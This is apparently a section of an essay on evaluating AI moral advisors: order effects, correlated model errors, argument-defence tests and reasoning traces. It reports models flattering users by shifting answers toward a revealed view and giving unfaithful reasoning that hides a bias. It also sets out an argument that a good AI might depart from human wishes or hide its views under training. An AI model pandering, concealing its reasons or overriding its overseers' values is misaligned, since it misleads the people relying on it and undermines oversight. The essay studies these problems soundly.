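An advisor's verdict should also stay the same when nothing relevant changes. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in professional philosophers by varying the order of cases, such as two versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push version, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who read Switch first tend to accept diverting the boxcar but condemn pushing the man, while people who read Push first are more likely to condemn both. The order effects were about as large in philosophers as in other people.

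At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. This is the standard explanation of why one may divert the boxcar but not push the man. In Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, pushed respondents in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among respondents with a PhD in philosophy and a speciality or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

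By then, all the philosophers had read the same cases. If 70% endorse the doctrine after one order and 28% after the other, roughly 42% or more would have answered differently had they read the cases in the other order. We can recognise this as a fault without having a view about trolleys. Schwitzgebel interprets it to mean that many philosophers judged the cases partly under the influence of the order and then chose a principle to fit their judgements. A panel may do the same with its ten cases. If it then chose an advisor for matching its judgements, the advisor would approve of a principle that the panel might not have held if it had started with a different case.

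The effect on principles may not be robust. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. The order of the cases didn't detectably affect whether philosophers endorsed double effect, since 59% did after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. But order still affected verdicts on the cases. Participants gave Push and Switch the same moral rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Philosophers were not detectably less susceptible, even if they claimed expertise on the problem or had a stable opinion beforehand. Making half the participants wait 15 seconds and consider other versions of each case before answering didn't reduce the effect either.

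The panel can run this test more thoroughly on an AI advisor than on a philosopher, because a philosopher would remember the first attempt. It can start a hundred fresh conversations, shuffle the cases in each, and ask about the promise principle at the end. If the endorsement depends heavily on which case came first, the panel shouldn't cite it. Even if the endorsement never changes, the advisor could still be mimicking human judgements consistently.

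### Agreement between separately built advisors

The panel might hope to do better by consulting several advisors, but the value of their agreement depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose nine models from different companies all endorse the promise principle, and each had a 0.9 probability of endorsing it if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If their errors are independent, the nine endorsements have a combined likelihood ratio of 9^9, or about 387 million, in favor of the principle.

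Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all nine absorbed the same opinion about promises from their training text and would say yes in either case. The ratio for nine yeses becomes

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^9) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1^9) ≈ 2.5

A single yes would have a ratio of 3.3, so a unanimous yes from nine models is weaker evidence than a yes from one. If the nine were tracking the truth separately, at least one would probably have made a mistake, so their perfect agreement suggests a shared source.

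Models from different companies make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than expected.

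Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a group of models adds to a single one. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

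k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been independent.

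Adding more models hardly helps. If φ stays at 0.391, the formula gives at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes, however many judges there are. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three tasks of this kind and found them worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Choosing models for their differences works better. In groups of five or seven, the researchers replaced at most two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that erred in different ways. This made the groups 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure and slightly more accurate.

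These experiments score models against human opinion, so if several models were right and most of the annotators wrong, the models would be counted as sharing an error. Models that perfectly mimicked human opinion would be counted as making no errors. Forecasting avoids this problem because events determine the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are less certain because some of the answers may have been in the training data.

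*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three possible causes: models learn from much of the same internet text, developers train them on similar human feedback, and their architectures are alike. The first two seem especially relevant to promises. Models that learned about promises from the same books and websites, and from raters with similar values, could all endorse the principle for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. None of these studies measured moral errors.

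### Whether the reasons withstand questioning

If the panel can't tell from the verdicts why the advisors agree, it can look at their reasons. But a model may only be imitating moral reasoning, which is known as the facsimile problem. Haas and colleagues recommend tests to expose imitation, assuming it should break down when someone challenges the individual steps of the model's argument.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) reports a test of this kind on nine models, using 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. Each model gave its verdict and its reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and asked the model the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one question might be how likely the predicted consequences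 are. Two AI judges scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The judges ignored whether they agreed with the verdict, so a follower of Ross and a utilitarian could both score well.

Most models defended their claims adequately under questioning. The judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18% of the 6,778 scored defences, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two-thirds of the failures. Models contradicted themselves in only 144 defences. More often, they weakened a claim when questioned. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which predicts that an imitation will collapse under questioning.

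That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't help the panel much, because a model could have learned from its training text how people answer standard objections. Lazar observes that current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a question. The panel can check this by asking one copy of its advisor to defend the promise principle and another to defend the utilitarian one, then questioning both. If readers who don't know what the advisor really concluded find the two defences equally good, the quality of its defence is no evidence for the principle. The panel also shouldn't choose advisors by their scores on such a test, because the scoring penalises a model for narrowing its claim under questioning, even if the objection was good, and so might favour the most stubborn advisor.

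Lazar judges an answer by whether it is *reasonable*, meaning well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. He chose this standard because he thinks people in a liberal democracy will go on disagreeing about deep moral questions, so he doesn't want to assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers. He distinguishes local competence, or reasoning well about one case, from global competence, or reaching verdicts on many cases that make sense together. He thinks models have largely achieved local competence for dilemmas in text, and that coherence across cases is the next challenge. If a model is coherent, we have more reason to believe that its stated justifications reflect what actually drives its verdicts, because it can't invent a new one for every case. But Ross's view and the utilitarians' both fall within the acceptable range, and each could be coherent, so an advisor can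 meet Lazar's standard on either side of the promise dispute.

### Reading the advisor's working

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the panel might look there for the real basis of the endorsement. Henselmans and colleagues compared this reasoning with the justification each model then gave the reader. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, a model used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and about 16% of the justifications. A panel that saw only the justifications might therefore think its advisor more utilitarian than the reasoning suggests.

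The reasoning isn't a dependable record either. Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased a model towards an answer, and the model wrote a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the bias. Companies also restrict what outsiders can read. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so the researchers couldn't score it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries, which may not accurately reflect the original.

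The panel can still check for pandering, much as Botas and colleagues did, by revealing its own view in only some conversations. Suppose the advisor says yes 60% of the time when the panel's view is hidden and 95% of the time when it is revealed, but never mentions that view in its written reasoning. The panel's view has then influenced the advisor's answers, and even a careful reading of the reasoning would not have shown this.

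### Training that may discourage doubt

Developers use *alignment training* to make an AI act as people intend. Some people who discuss AI safety worry that this training could also suppress reasoning that casts doubt on human values. They note that philosophers haven't settled what values are or what, if anything, makes them correct, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about this. On some of the open views, such as moral realism, people could be badly wrong about what matters, and a good agent might have to depart from their wishes. So an AI that reasoned well about philosophy would have some doubt that it should follow human values. If training penalises such doubt, the AI may learn to reason badly about the subject, adopt whichever theory makes its training look justified, or hide what it thinks.

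If this is right, the panel's difficulty begins before it selects any advisor, because training would already have discouraged an aligned AI from disapproving of common human values, whether or not those values were correct. The AI's approval would therefore be weak evidence for them.

One reply is that developers could separate the tasks. One system could do philosophical research without acting on it, another could draw on that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others could simply follow instructions. This would help the panel only if the developers did not grade the research system on agreement with them. Alignment training also may not have to produce certainty. An AI could learn to acknowledge moral uncertainty and still do what people ask, as a civil servant can carry out a policy while doubting that it is wise.

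The argument is about what training might reward, and it includes no measurements. Developers could test for the effect by asking the same model about rival moral principles before and after alignment training. If the trained model raised fewer objections to popular values but found just as many flaws in arguments on other subjects, that would support the worry. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because a model without such training may be too incoherent to give a clear opinion about promises.
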